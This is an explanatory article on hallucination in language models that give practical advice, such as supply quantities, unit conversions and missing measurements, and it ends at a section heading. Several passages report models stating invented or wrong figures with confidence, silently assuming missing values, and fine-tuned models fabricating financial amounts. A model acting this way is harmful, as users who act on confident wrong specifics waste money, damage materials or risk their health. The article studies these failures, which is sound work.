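# Confident but wrong specifics: hallucination in language models that give practical advice

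## What counts as a hallucination in practical advice?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, which are programs that reply to text with text. A hallucination is a plausible statement that a model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported. In practical advice, meaning answers about how to cook, build, repair, dose or measure something, the false part is often a single detail, or "wrong specific", such as an oven temperature, a drying time, a part number or the number of bags to buy. The rest of the answer may be sensible, and the wording may give no sign of which detail is wrong.

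### How a model produces an answer

A model reads and writes text in tokens, chunks that average about three-quarters of an English word. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) describes the model as a function that takes a string of tokens and returns a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the string and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The model produces a figure such as "25 minutes" in the same way as the words around it. It doesn't look the number up unless the developer has connected it to a search engine or another tool.

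The probabilities depend on billions of adjustable numbers, the model's weights, which developers usually set in two stages. During pretraining, the model processes an enormous amount of text, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make it better at predicting each next word. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) notes that this text has no labels marking statements as true or false. After pretraining, the model can predict text but is not yet much of an assistant. Post-training then shifts the probabilities towards good replies. Developers may train the model on sample questions with ideal answers, or reward replies that a second model grades highly or that match a known correct answer.

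A question with a single right answer can then lead to a correct answer, an error, or an abstention, in which the model declines to answer. Saying "I don't know" and asking for a missing measurement both count as abstentions. The number of errors a model makes depends partly on how often it abstains. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models, most of them from 2024, on thousands of short factual questions drawn from Wikipedia. GPT-4o declined about 4% of the questions and got 45% of the rest wrong. Llama-3.1-405B declined 57% and got 27% of the rest wrong. Llama made fewer false statements, but it also gave far fewer correct answers (32% of all questions, against 53% for GPT-4o).

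A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, if it gives a hundred answers with 80% confidence, about eighty of them should be correct. A model can be well calibrated even if it can answer few questions correctly. OpenAI gives the example of a small model that has learned no Māori and can answer "I don't know" to a question in that language, whereas a model that has learned some Māori has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

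### What researchers mean by the word

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term "hallucination" to machine translation, where it had the narrower meaning of output unrelated to the sentence being translated. Researchers working on summaries then applied it to any passage that the source document did not support, even if the passage was true. Once models began answering questions without a source document, people also began using the word for statements that conflict with facts about the world.

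The main distinction in the literature, between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations, dates from the earlier period. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the text the model was given, as when the user writes that a wall is 3 metres high and the answer treats it as 4. An extrinsic hallucination asserts something the model's training data do not support. Bang and colleagues tried to provoke the extrinsic kind by asking about things that do not exist, such as a printer from a made-up brand. GPT-4o failed to decline in about 42% of such cases.

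Unlike many other researchers, Bang and colleagues call a falsehood that a model repeats from its training data a factuality error, not a hallucination. They separate the two because the remedies differ. Abstaining reduces hallucination without adding knowledge, while looking things up adds knowledge. The distinction is sensible for research on training but awkward for practical advice, because the user gets the same wrong number either way and almost nobody outside the developer can inspect the training data. Bang and colleagues themselves had to assume that the training data included Wikipedia. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses the broader sense of plausible falsehoods, which is more workable here.

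Liu and colleagues argue that nobody should call an answer a hallucination without first naming the reference that settles what is true, the part of it available to the model, and the rule for resolving conflicts between sources. In their notation, an answer *y* to a question *x* hallucinates if it contains at least one claim *c* for which *T*(*x*, *c*) = false, where the truth function *T* depends on the chosen reference and conflict rule. The function can also return "unknown", which does not by itself make a claim a hallucination. A question about grout doesn't require this much formalism, but the point still applies, because the label on the bag, a general handbook and the local building code can give three different figures, and someone has to decide which one governs.

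Some researchers also require that the error be confident. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, would reserve the word for confident errors because these give the reader no cue to check. Of the 91 papers they audited from five major conferences, only 35% defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 agreed that researchers should keep hallucination apart from expressed uncertainty, and four had done so in their own work. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025), in *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking*, similarly require that the statement come without qualifying language and that a capable expert judge it incoherent, false or unverified. One of their examples of qualifying language is advice to consult a healthcare provider. On a literal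 reading, a wrong dose followed by a stock disclaimer would not count as a hallucination, which seems too generous because such a disclaimer does not identify the doubtful number.

Kim and colleagues divide confident errors into two kinds by rewording the question, with about ten versions being enough, and checking whether any reply is correct. If one is, the original error was a "semantic illusion", named after the way people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know it was Noah. If every reply is wrong and none expresses doubt, the error is a "confabulation", and the model probably needs outside information. The tester must already know the right answer, so the method is useful to researchers but not to someone seeking advice.

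Outside research papers, people use "hallucination" even more loosely. In *Is the LLM response wrong, or have you just failed to iterate*, the software developer Simon Willison quotes Mike Caulfield, who writes about checking online information. Caulfield complained in 2025 that the term is now "nearly worthless" because it once described invented claims and now covers any mistake or imperfect summary. In his example, Google's AI search had correctly summarized web pages that were themselves wrong. Willison had met the same objection in 2024, after he applied the word to a Google overview that announced a sequel to the film *Encanto* based on a fan-fiction site. He conceded that the model had summarized the site properly, but held that the system as a whole had still produced a false statement.

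Ehud Reiter raises a different problem in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, one that matters more for practical advice. Most papers treat hallucination as a yes/no label, which hides how serious each error is. A summary of a medical consultation that wrongly says the patient was vomiting could change the treatment, while one that wrongly says the patient's wife was vomiting probably won't. A system that hallucinates more can therefore be better if fewer of its hallucinations cause harm. The same is true of advice on cooking or car repair. A wrong resting time for pancake batter and a wrong internal temperature for chicken each count as one error, but only the wrong temperature can make a family ill.

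### Kinds of error in a practical answer

An invented value stated as fact is clearly a hallucination. For example, someone asks for the part number of a washing machine's drain pump and gets a correctly formatted number that no manufacturer has ever issued. A model can also invent a product feature. Willison records that in 2025 ChatGPT was sending people to the sheet-music service Soundslice to import guitar tablature typed as plain text. The service could not do this until its developer, Adrian Holovaty, eventually built the feature.

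A real value from the wrong context is harder to classify. Suppose a cook in Britain asks how many millilitres are in a pint and the answer is 473, which is correct for the American pint but 95 ml too low for the British one. The training data surely support the figure, so under Bang and colleagues' definition it may not be a hallucination, unless the cook had mentioned Britain and the answer didn't take that into account. Reiter would call it a hallucination, because he counts any statement that leads the reader to believe something untrue, even if the statement is literally correct. His example is a basketball report that names one team's top scorer and then adds that Isaiah Thomas scored 15 points, which is true, although Thomas played for the other team.

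Whether arithmetic errors count as hallucinations is also disputed. Suppose an answer uses a wall area of 80 square metres, counting both coats, and a coverage of 10 square metres per litre, but says the job needs 6 litres of paint instead of 8. The coverage figure is right, and only the division is wrong. Nothing has been made up, so this is not a hallucination in Caulfield's older sense. Kalai and colleagues, however, class a comparable error as an intrinsic hallucination. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, the model DeepSeek-V3 returned 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The paint answer also meets Liu and colleagues' formal test, which requires only a false claim.

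An answer that rests on an unstated assumption may be correct in general but wrong for the user's situation. Suppose a user asks how many rolls of wallpaper are needed for a room 12 metres around, and standard rolls are about 10 metres long and 53 centimetres wide. If the ceiling is 2.4 metres high, each roll yields four strips and the job takes six rolls, ignoring doors and pattern matching. If the ceiling is 3 metres high, each roll yields only three strips and the job takes eight. An answer of "six rolls" that never mentions the ceiling contains no invented fact or arithmetic error. Whether it is a hallucination depends on whether the reference used to judge the answer includes the room's true height, which the model had no access to. The model could have avoided the problem by asking for the height or stating its assumption.

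An omission is a failure but not a hallucination, since the answer asserts nothing false. *How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model's recipe for glazed nuts in a slow cooker that left out the cooking times and did not specify when the lid should be on, and instructions for selling a share in a jointly owned flat that skipped a compulsory 30-day wait. The paper classes both as critical failures, meaning errors or omissions serious enough to stop the user from reaching the goal. Instructions can fail in this way even when every step is true, and a hallucinated detail may be harmless. Missing steps are also hard to notice. Willison makes this point about research reports written by AI, where readers can catch most inventions by following the references but have no reference to alert them to what was left out.

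It is often impossible to tell from the answer alone whether a figure was invented, borrowed from another context or miscalculated. It is usually easier to tell whether the figure is wrong for the job, because someone can check it against the right manual or label. "Wrong specific" therefore covers any figure that is wrong for the job, however it arose.

### Why practical advice differs from trivia

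People often ask language models for practical advice. Chatterji and colleagues ran automated classifiers on one message from each of about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations from May 2024 to June 2025, and found that 8.5% of the messages sought how-to advice. ChatGPT was handling 18 billion messages a week by July 2025, so that share would be roughly 1.5 billion a week. The number of answers people act on is probably higher, because recipes, health and fitness questions, and calculations fall into separate categories.

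More recent figures are less detailed. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports more than a billion ChatGPT users and still lists practical guidance, the broader category that includes how-to advice, among the leading uses, but it gives no separate share for how-to advice. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults, in which about four in ten said they used chatbots to search for information, and a quarter or fewer said they used them for medical advice or for diet and fitness.

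Chatterji and colleagues distinguish practical guidance from information-seeking, and their distinction also explains why practical guidance is harder to check. The qualifying times for the Boston Marathon are the same for everyone, so a runner can look them up, but a training plan for one runner's fitness and goals exists only in the answer. Similarly, no page lists the amount of concrete in a particular slab, though the user can check the parts of the calculation if the answer shows them.

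Precision doesn't help readers spot hallucinations in practical advice. Kalai and colleagues observe that bluffs on exams tend to be overconfident and specific, such as "September 30" when the honest answer would be "sometime in autumn." Unnecessary precision in a trivia answer might make a reader suspicious, but someone mixing plaster needs an exact amount of water, so an exact figure looks helpful.

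Users may also discover errors in practical advice too late to avoid the harm. Willison calls invented functions in computer code the least dangerous kind of mistake these models make, and a program will normally stop with an error when it reaches a call to a function that does not exist. Physical work has no such built-in check. A user who was told to buy too little tile adhesive finds out when it runs out with a third of the floor still bare, and one who was given the wrong tightening torque finds out when the bolt shears, possibly weeks later. By then the user has spent the money or damaged the part. Norman and colleagues describe chatbot answers that would have given voters the wrong date for early voting, an error a voter might well not discover until arriving at a closed polling place.

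## How does a model arrive at a made-up supply amount?

The number of bags of concrete to buy depends on the size of the job, a rate figure (how much concrete one bag makes), and an allowance for waste. Any of these, or the arithmetic that combines them, can be wrong while the rest are right. If an answer gives only the total, the reader can't tell which part is wrong.

### The four parts of a supply amount

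For a rectangular slab, the number of bags is

*N* = *L* × *W* × *D* × (1 + *w*) ÷ *y*, rounded up,

where *L*, *W* and *D* are the length, width and depth in metres, *w* is the share added for waste, and *y* is the yield, meaning the volume of concrete that one bag makes, in cubic metres.

The model gets each part in a different way. Only the user knows the dimensions, so the model must read them in the question or assume them. Users rarely state the yield, so a model without a search tool must recall it from training. The model has to choose a waste allowance, and 10% is common, but 5% would be reasonable for a simple shape. The arithmetic is the only part the model can work out for itself, and the only part with a single right answer regardless of the bag or the site.

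A slab 4 m long, 3 m wide and 10 cm deep has a volume of 4 × 3 × 0.1 = 1.2 cubic metres. If a bag makes 0.010 cubic metres, the job needs 120 bags, or 132 with 10% for waste. Each later row of the table changes one thing.

| What the model does | Calculation | Bags | With 10% for waste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gets every part right | 1.2 ÷ 0.010 | 120 | 132 |
| Recalls a yield of 0.012 | 1.2 ÷ 0.012 | 100 | 110 |
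| Assumes a depth of 5 cm | 0.6 ÷ 0.010 | 60 | 66 |
| Converts 10 cm to 0.01 m | 0.12 ÷ 0.010 | 12 | 14 |

The total of 12 is the easiest to recognise as wrong. Concrete weighs roughly 2.3 tonnes per cubic metre, so this slab will weigh nearly three tonnes, and twelve bags light enough to carry can't weigh that much. The totals of 60, 100 and 110 all look reasonable to anyone who hasn't done the calculation, but even 100 bags would leave two of the slab's twelve square metres unfilled.

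Even a formal test might not flag that shortfall. *Handoff-H1* (2026) evaluates an AI system that works out materials from construction drawings, and accepts any quantity within 25% of the approved figure. By that standard, 100 bags would pass for a 120-bag job. Two errors can also cancel out. A yield of 0.012 with a 20% waste allowance gives 120 bags, the same as the correct yield with no allowance.

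A model can also calculate the right volume and then round it to the wrong amount. One question in *CEQuest* (2025), a set of test questions on construction estimating, involved a slab of 5.33 cubic yards. Most of the five models tested, including GPT-4.1, rounded to the nearest whole number and chose 5 cubic yards, about 6% too little. Professional estimators round up because a small surplus costs much less than running out halfway through a pour.

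### Checking the yield against the bag

The yield of 0.010 in the example is a convenient round number, and whether it is correct depends mainly on the bag's weight. The table below applies manufacturers' yields to the same slab. The yields come from the data sheets for Boral Cement's *Concrete Mix*, Easy Mix's *Super Strength Concrete*, Quikrete's *Concrete Mix*, Kilsaran's *Multi-Purpose Concrete* and Nippon Paint's *CMI Concrete Mix G30* (2025), and from an Easy Mix sheet for a 30 kg bag (2020).

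| Bag | Manufacturer | Yield (cubic metres) | Bags for 1.2 cubic metres | With 10% for waste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 kg | Boral Cement | 0.0093 | 130 | 143 |
| 20 kg | Easy Mix | 0.009 | 134 | 147 |
| 22.6 kg (50 lb) | Quikrete | 0.0104 | 116 | 127 |
| 25 kg | Kilsaran | 0.0125 | 96 | 106 |
| 27.2 kg (60 lb) | Quikrete | 0.0127 | 95 | 104 |
| 30 kg | Easy Mix | 0.0151 | 80 | 88 |
| 36.2 kg (80 lb) | Quikrete | 0.017 | 71 | 78 |
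| 40 kg | Nippon Paint | 0.02 | 60 | 66 |

A yield of 0.010 suits a bag of about 22 kg. It is slightly too high for a 20 kg bag, so a buyer who follows the "correct" answer of 132 and buys 20 kg bags from Boral gets 1.22 cubic metres of concrete, and the error in the yield uses up almost all of the waste allowance. The "wrong" yield of 0.012 is close to the true value for a 25 kg bag, so a model that gives it may have recalled a real value from the wrong context rather than invented one. The total of 60 bags, which results from assuming too thin a slab, is exactly right for the full 10 cm if the bags weigh 40 kg. Nobody can tell whether a total is correct without knowing the bag size.

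Manufacturers' figures are sometimes inconsistent too. Boral lists 108 bags to the cubic metre, which makes 130 bags for this slab. But the same sheet lists one bag as covering 1.1 square metres at a depth of about 10 mm, which is 0.011 cubic metres a bag, or 110 bags for the slab. Kilsaran's table lists one bag as making 0.01 cubic metres and 40 bags as making 0.5, or 0.0125 each. A buyer would get 120 bags using the first row and 96 using the last. A model could reproduce either sheet perfectly and still give an amount that is a fifth out.

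A recalled yield for concrete can be checked with a simple calculation. The finished volume is roughly the weight of the dry mix plus the water, divided by the density of wet concrete. The Easy Mix specifications list 1.9 litres of water for a 20 kg bag and a density of about 2,400 kg per cubic metre. Dividing 21.9 by 2,400 gives about 0.0091 cubic metres, in line with the stated 9 litres. A model that does this calculation could reject a yield of 0.012 cubic metres, provided it knows that the bag weighs 20 kg. Paint coverage has no equally simple check, because it depends on how much the wall absorbs.

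### How models handle numbers

In a written number, each digit's position sets its value, but tokens don't follow that system. Ni (2026) explains in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, a survey that includes new experiments, that the usual method of building tokens merges strings of characters that often occur together. As a result, 12345 may be a single token while 12346 becomes "123" and "46". The decimals 9.11 and 9.9 both split at the point, leaving "11" to compare with "9". Ni gives this as the reason for models' well-known mistake of calling 9.11 the larger number. Some developers have changed the method. Llama 3, for example, splits long numbers into groups of three digits.

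Ni tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 on 44 combinations of basic tasks and number formats, such as comparing decimals or adding fractions. With numbers of familiar length, GPT-5.4 got 77% of answers exactly right, Claude 82%, and Gemini with minimal reasoning 93%. With longer numbers, these scores fell to 40%, 50% and 63%. Claude could compare much longer decimals than the other two, and Gemini was best at counting digits. Ni attributes such differences to how each model splits numbers, but the evidence is indirect because the models differ in many other ways. The slab calculation never needs more than a few digits, so the drop on long numbers matters less for shopping.

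Round numbers, small whole numbers and common dates also dominate training text, according to Ni, who cites earlier work in which a model's accuracy on sums depended more on how often the numbers in them appeared in training than on the model's size.

Models sometimes avoid round numbers in their own answers, though. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) examines which number a model picks when it may choose any in a range. Models with only pretraining picked multiples of 5 somewhat more often than chance (1.41 times as often in the range 1 to 10, and 1.10 times in the range 1 to 100). Models after post-training avoided round numbers, presumably because those seem less random. The experiment did not test recalled rate figures. For a bag yield, the most likely distortion is towards a round value such as 0.010, because manufacturers round their figures in the same way.

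#### Units

A quantity consists of a number and a unit, and a model can get one right and the other wrong. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) studied comparisons such as 110 cm against 1.2 m. The models' answers fitted better with separate cues from the size of the number and the size of the unit than with converting both quantities to the same unit, as a person would. The errors clustered where the two quantities were close.

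The slip that turns 120 bags into 12 closely resembles errors found in an experiment on word problems. In *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, Atta-Duncan (2026) ran 3,600 short problems through four downloadable models, rewriting many of them so that the quantities stayed the same but their form changed. When the rewrite stated the quantities in a smaller unit but still asked for the answer in the larger one, Mistral Small 4's accuracy fell from 98% to 70%. Of its 301 errors, 265 were off by a factor of exactly 10, 100 or 1,000. In one problem, a carpenter cuts 11 boards, each 330 centimetres long, and the question asks for the total in metres. Mistral correctly worked out 3,630 centimetres but answered 3,630 metres instead of 36.3.

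Not all models have this weakness. The other systems in Atta-Duncan's experiment answered 97% or more of the converted problems correctly, and Mistral did so badly in only two of the four types of problem. Mistral also ran with its reasoning mode switched off. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) reports a similar split between models. The experimenters planted a wrong unit conversion partway through a model's working. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mistral Large were largely unaffected, but GPT-4o mini used the wrong value and reported a final answer of 9,600 seconds. The models often stopped to check when the planted error was in the arithmetic, but they frequently continued past unit errors without mentioning them.

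A model may also have a default set of units. In *On Generalization across Measurement Systems* (2025), seven models answered questions about public finances correctly 63% of the time when the amounts were in US dollars, 47% in pounds sterling and 39% in New Zealand dollars. If something similar happens with bag sizes, a model might use the yield of an American 80 lb bag for a customer whose shop sells 20 kg bags, and answer 71 bags when the job needs about 130.

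#### Wording

The form of a number can affect a model's answer even when the unit stays the same. When Atta-Duncan replaced decimals with equal fractions, such as 3/4 for 0.75, accuracy fell by 6 to 9 percentage points for the Qwen and Mistral models but did not fall for GPT-OSS-20B. Writing "twelve" for 12 made almost no difference to accuracy for any of them.

Longer questions can also cause trouble. Ni tested models on versions of school maths problems with new numbers, then added a clause to each problem. GPT-5.4's score fell only from 97% to 94%. Gemini 3's fell from 78% to 56% even with extended reasoning, while Claude Opus 4.6's rose from 76% to 86%. Gemini had done better than GPT-5.4 on the bare number tasks, so a model that is good at isolated sums may still pick the wrong numbers out of a paragraph about someone's patio.

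### What reasoning and calculators fix

Arithmetic has largely stopped being a source of wrong supply amounts, because most current assistants can write out intermediate steps before answering, and many can use a calculator or run a short program. With extended reasoning, Gemini 3's score on Ni's long-number tasks rose from 63% to 85%, although it used 21 times as many tokens and did slightly worse on numbers of familiar length. A calculator is more reliable still, because it gives exact results for numbers of any length. Even without reasoning or a calculator, models rarely get simple sums wrong. The models in Atta-Duncan's experiment, mostly small and running without reasoning, solved 97% to nearly 100% of the problems in their original form.

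Neither method helps as much with the numbers that go into the calculation. In Ni's experiment, reasoning raised accuracy by 29 percentage points on long calculations but by only 9 on tasks such as comparing numbers or converting their format. Ni also points out that a model with a calculator still has to find the right quantities, keep track of the units and set up the correct equation. A calculator gives exactly 100 for 1.2 ÷ 0.012, but that result doesn't show that the yield, 0.012, belongs to a different bag.

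Reasoning helps in some cases. A model that writes out "10 cm = 0.01 m" has at least exposed the mistake, and it may then identify 12 bags as far too few for the job. Extra steps cannot reveal which product is on the shelf or how deep the user wants the slab. The errors most likely to remain are therefore a wrong rate recalled from memory and an unstated assumption.

### Silent assumptions about missing measurements

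Suppose the user gives the slab's length and width but forgets the depth. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, sort the possible replies to questions of this kind into five types:

- **Silent hallucination:** the model fills the gap with an invented value and doesn't mention it ("You need 60 bags").
- **Explicit assumption:** it gives a definite answer but states the value it assumed ("60 bags, assuming a depth of 5 cm").
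- **Abstention:** it says that the question can't be answered as it stands.
- **Conditional answer:** it leaves the unknown in the formula ("12 bags for every centimetre of depth").
- **Question:** it asks how deep the slab will be.

Tong and colleagues rank asking a question highest, then giving a conditional answer, then abstaining. They penalize answers that rest on an assumption, and penalize silent assumptions more than explicit ones. For shopping advice, ranking an explicit assumption below abstention seems too strict. A user who needs a depth of 10 cm can read "60 bags, assuming a depth of 5 cm" and double the figure, while a refusal gives them no figure to adjust.

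Training a model to be better at maths can make it more likely to assume missing information without saying so. Tong and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on problems that all had answers, rewarding it for correct results. Its accuracy on a school maths test rose from 84% to 94%, but its score for handling missing information fell from 23 to 9. The score of a 14-billion-parameter version fell from 29 to 5. These models are small by current standards, but the mechanism is easy to understand because a model trained only on complete problems gets no extra reward for checking whether anything is missing.

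Real questions often lack more than one detail. A request for "enough concrete for a 4 by 3 metre slab" leaves out both the depth and the bag size. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, tested models including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash on problems with up to four missing facts, which the models could request one at a time. The models usually recognized that something was missing but underestimated how much. In logic problems with two missing facts, they underestimated the number missing about four times as often as they overestimated it, and many stopped asking before they had enough to settle the answer. They solved the same logic problems once the researchers supplied every missing value, so they had trouble gathering the information rather than using it.

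However, the simplest maths problems in that work, adapted from school exercises, were so easy for the models that Huang and colleagues had to build a harder version. A slab calculation is much closer to a school exercise than to a logic puzzle, so current models can probably identify the missing depth when prompted to ask for information, though an ordinary chat doesn't prompt them to do so.

Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, removed details such as the place or time period from research questions. They gave the original and shortened versions to three AI agents that search the web and write reports, including one built on GPT-5.4. Most often the agents showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing. When they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and carried on instead of asking. The reports based on the shortened questions answered the original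 question less well, but their citations supported the text about as well. The agents also drew their search terms less from the user's words and more from what the models had learned in training.

When asked how much of a supply to buy, a model could correctly cite the yield of a bag the user isn't buying. A web search can correct a misremembered figure, but it can't provide a measurement that has to be taken in the user's garden.

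In Wen and colleagues' study, the agents' reports were no better when they stated an assumption, and in three of four conditions they lost more quality than reports that ignored the missing information. The researchers suggest that the agents may have noticed only the more serious omissions, in which case the comparison is weak evidence about whether stating an assumption helps. The comparison also covered only the reports, not what a reader could do after seeing the assumption.

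Many assumptions turn out to be right, which makes the wrong ones harder to notice. Huang and colleagues found that a 30-billion-parameter model could correctly answer roughly 60% to 70% of the cases in one medical test using only the incomplete opening information. Similarly, 10 cm is a common depth for a garden slab, so a model that always assumed it would often give the right total. The total would be wrong for a thin path or a base for a heavy shed, but the answer would look the same.

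A detail included in the question may still have little effect on the answer. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) had GPT-4o and three versions of GPT-5.4 divide money among 20 investment products for 1,000 fictional clients. Each profile gave the client's age, income, savings and other circumstances, but for most of the models, the client's stated risk tolerance accounted for 57% to 88% of what predicted the recommendation. For GPT-5.4, the largest of the newer models, the predictive weight was spread more evenly across the details. Writing out a formula gives some protection, because a depth used in the calculation has to affect the total.

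### When a model becomes more fluent with numbers

*When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (Li and Liu, 2026) found, in a small experiment on financial summaries, that a model with more specialist training invented more figures. Li and Liu took Mistral-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose model with 7 billion parameters, and fine-tuned it (trained it further on a narrower set of examples). They trained one version on 1,000 examples of financial writing tasks, and another on those examples plus 500 financial questions and answers and 2,000 calculation exercises.

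The models then summarized 240 financial texts, including 80 excerpts from real company reports. Li and Liu counted a summary as containing an overt fabrication if it included an amount of money not in the source. The rate was 5.4% for the original model, 82.5% for the version trained on financial writing, and 90.8% for the one that also had the calculation exercises. The abstract puts the last figure at 98%, but the results tables do not support that. The original model's true rate was probably close to zero, because most of the summaries the automatic check flagged had copied a real amount correctly.

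In one source text, a company's data centre revenue had grown by 142%, but the text contained no dollar amounts. The original model repeated the 142%. Both fine-tuned versions gave revenue of 1.3 billion dollars, with growth of 13% in one summary and 11% in the other. The figure "USD 1011 million" appeared in half of the summaries from the version with calculation training, whatever the source was about. Li and Liu call this template injection, meaning that the model has learned that a financial summary contains a revenue figure and a cash flow figure, so it supplies typical ones when the source has none.

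Being able to calculate and being able to tell when to leave a number out seem to be separate skills. A version of the model trained only on calculations came within 1% of the right answer on 32% of 50 problems, while the original model did so on none, but the calculation exercises didn't show when to leave a number out. The same could happen with supply amounts. A model trained on many builders' estimates learns that the answer should include a bag yield and what one looks like, so it can produce a believable value whether or not it has learned the right one.

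The headline figures overstate the case against the calculation exercises themselves. To check whether the amount of training mattered, Li and Liu trained another version on 3,500 examples of financial writing alone, and its fabrication rate was 64.6%. They attribute the 26-point gap between that and 90.8% to the added content. But the 64.6% version often got stuck repeating one sentence, which left less room for invented amounts and lowered its fabrication rate. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of the calculation exercises from that of the 500 questions and answers. And on source texts that contained no amounts, the version with calculation training had a slightly lower fabrication rate than the one trained on 1,000 writing examples (90.0% against 96.7%).

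The result may not carry over to practical advice. It comes from one small model, fine-tuned on short, largely artificial examples that could easily teach it stock phrases. Larger models with more varied training might be less affected, as Li and Liu acknowledge. The task also differs, since a summary can leave out a figure that the source lacks, whereas an answer to "how many bags?" depends on the yield of each bag. The experiment shows that fine-tuning can make a model much more likely to invent numbers, but it does not show how often a current assistant would invent the yield of a bag of concrete.

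## Why does training leave models guessing?

A model that hasn't learned how much area a tin of a particular sealant covers often gives a figure anyway instead of declining. Kalai and colleagues trace this tendency to both stages of training. They prove that pretraining leads to errors even when the training text contains none. They argue that post-training fails to remove those errors because developers grade models on tests that can award points for a guess but never for "I don't know". Their preprint appeared in September 2025, and *Nature* published a later version in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations*.

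### Generating answers and labelling them

The proof connects generating an answer with the simpler task of labelling a given answer as valid or wrong. A language model can do the labelling because it assigns a probability to every possible answer. An answer counts as valid if its probability exceeds a set threshold, and as wrong otherwise. In the labelling test that Kalai and colleagues define, half the answers are valid ones from the training text and half are wrong ones drawn at random.

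Their Theorem 1 relates the error rates on the two tasks:

*H* ≥ 2*M* − *v*/*e* − *δ*

Here *H* is the share of the model's generated answers that are wrong, and *M* is the share of test answers it mislabels. The fraction *v*/*e* is the largest number of valid answers to any question divided by the smallest number of wrong ones, and the labelling threshold is 1/*e*. The last term, *δ*, measures miscalibration as the gap between the share of the model's own answers with a probability above the threshold and the share of training answers with a probability above it.

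A model generates wrong answers at least about twice as often as it mislabels answers, as long as *v*/*e* and *δ* are small. *v*/*e* is usually small because most factual questions have far more wrong answers than right ones. For example, a birthday question has 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", so *v*/*e* is about 0.5%.

The factor of two arises because half of the test's answers are correct and half are wrong. If the model labels a wrong answer as valid, it has given that answer a probability above the threshold and will sometimes generate it. If it labels a correct answer as wrong, it has given that answer too little probability, and a calibrated model then has probability left over for other answers below the threshold, nearly all of which are false. Each kind of mistake can affect only half of the test, so *M* is half as large as the resulting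 error in generated text.

If the coverage rate of an obscure sealant never appears in the training text and fifty figures are plausible, a model with no basis for choosing among them gives each a probability of 2%. The threshold is 1/49, slightly more than 2%, so the model labels all fifty figures as wrong, including the true one. It mislabels half of the test, so *M* is 0.5. No answer is above the threshold, so *δ* is zero. The theorem gives a minimum error rate of 2 × 0.5 − 1/49, or about 98%, and the model's actual error rate is 49 in 50, also 98%.

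By contrast, the training text repeats many times that an inch is 25.4 millimetres. A model gives that answer almost all the probability and labels it as valid and the alternatives as wrong. *M* is then zero, and the theorem sets no minimum error rate.

Without the calibration term the theorem would be false, because a model that replied "I don't know" to everything would never make an error. Its *δ* would be close to 1, since all of its own answers are above the threshold and very few of the training answers are. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture that Kalai gave at MIT, explains why pretraining tends to reduce a large *δ*. Suppose a developer multiplied the probability of every answer above the threshold by 1 + *α* and then rescaled all the probabilities to sum to 1. As *α* moves away from zero, the loss (the measure of prediction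 error that pretraining minimizes) changes at a rate whose size is exactly *δ*. If *δ* isn't zero, this simple adjustment would make the model better at predicting text, so training still has room to improve it.

Measurements on real models are consistent with this. OpenAI's plots for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards good answers.

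### Facts that appear only once

A second result estimates how many errors to expect when the facts follow no pattern. Kalai and colleagues show that, with a probability of at least 99%,

*H* ≥ *s* − 2/*e* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

where *N* is the number of training examples and *s* is the number of questions that appear with an answer exactly once, divided by *N*. The term containing *N* matters only for small amounts of data. It is 0.90 for ten thousand examples, which makes the result useless, but 0.12 for a million and 0.005 for a billion. With enough data, the hallucination rate after pretraining is therefore at least roughly the share of facts seen exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

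The link between facts seen once and errors goes back to Alan Turing, who used one-off observations to estimate how much a sample had missed. Suppose the staff of a hardware shop record 100 customer questions, and 20 of them concern a product that nobody else asked about. The chance that the next question concerns a product not yet on the list is then about 20%. In the same way, the facts that appear only once in training text can be used to estimate how many products the text left out. Most of the predicted errors involve those missing products, while the model may well have memorized a coverage rate that appeared once.

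The result is also an average over questions asked in the same proportions as in the training text, most of which would be about common things, such as inches and pints. The error rate would be much higher for someone who asks only about obscure sealants, and close to the 98% in the example if the model has learned nothing about them.

Little of this is specific to language models or to predicting the next word. Kalai and colleagues compare it to sorting photographs of pets. With enough labelled photos, a program can learn to tell cats from dogs, but no program can learn to tell a pet's birthday from its picture. Spelling, like telling cats from dogs, can be learned from enough examples, which is why models rarely misspell words even when they get the facts wrong.

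Models make some errors even when there is a pattern to learn, because they can't represent it well. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in DEEPSEEK, which it receives as chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE" rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly found one D. Kalai and colleagues conclude that R1 is a better model for this task.

### Why a guess scores better than "I don't know"

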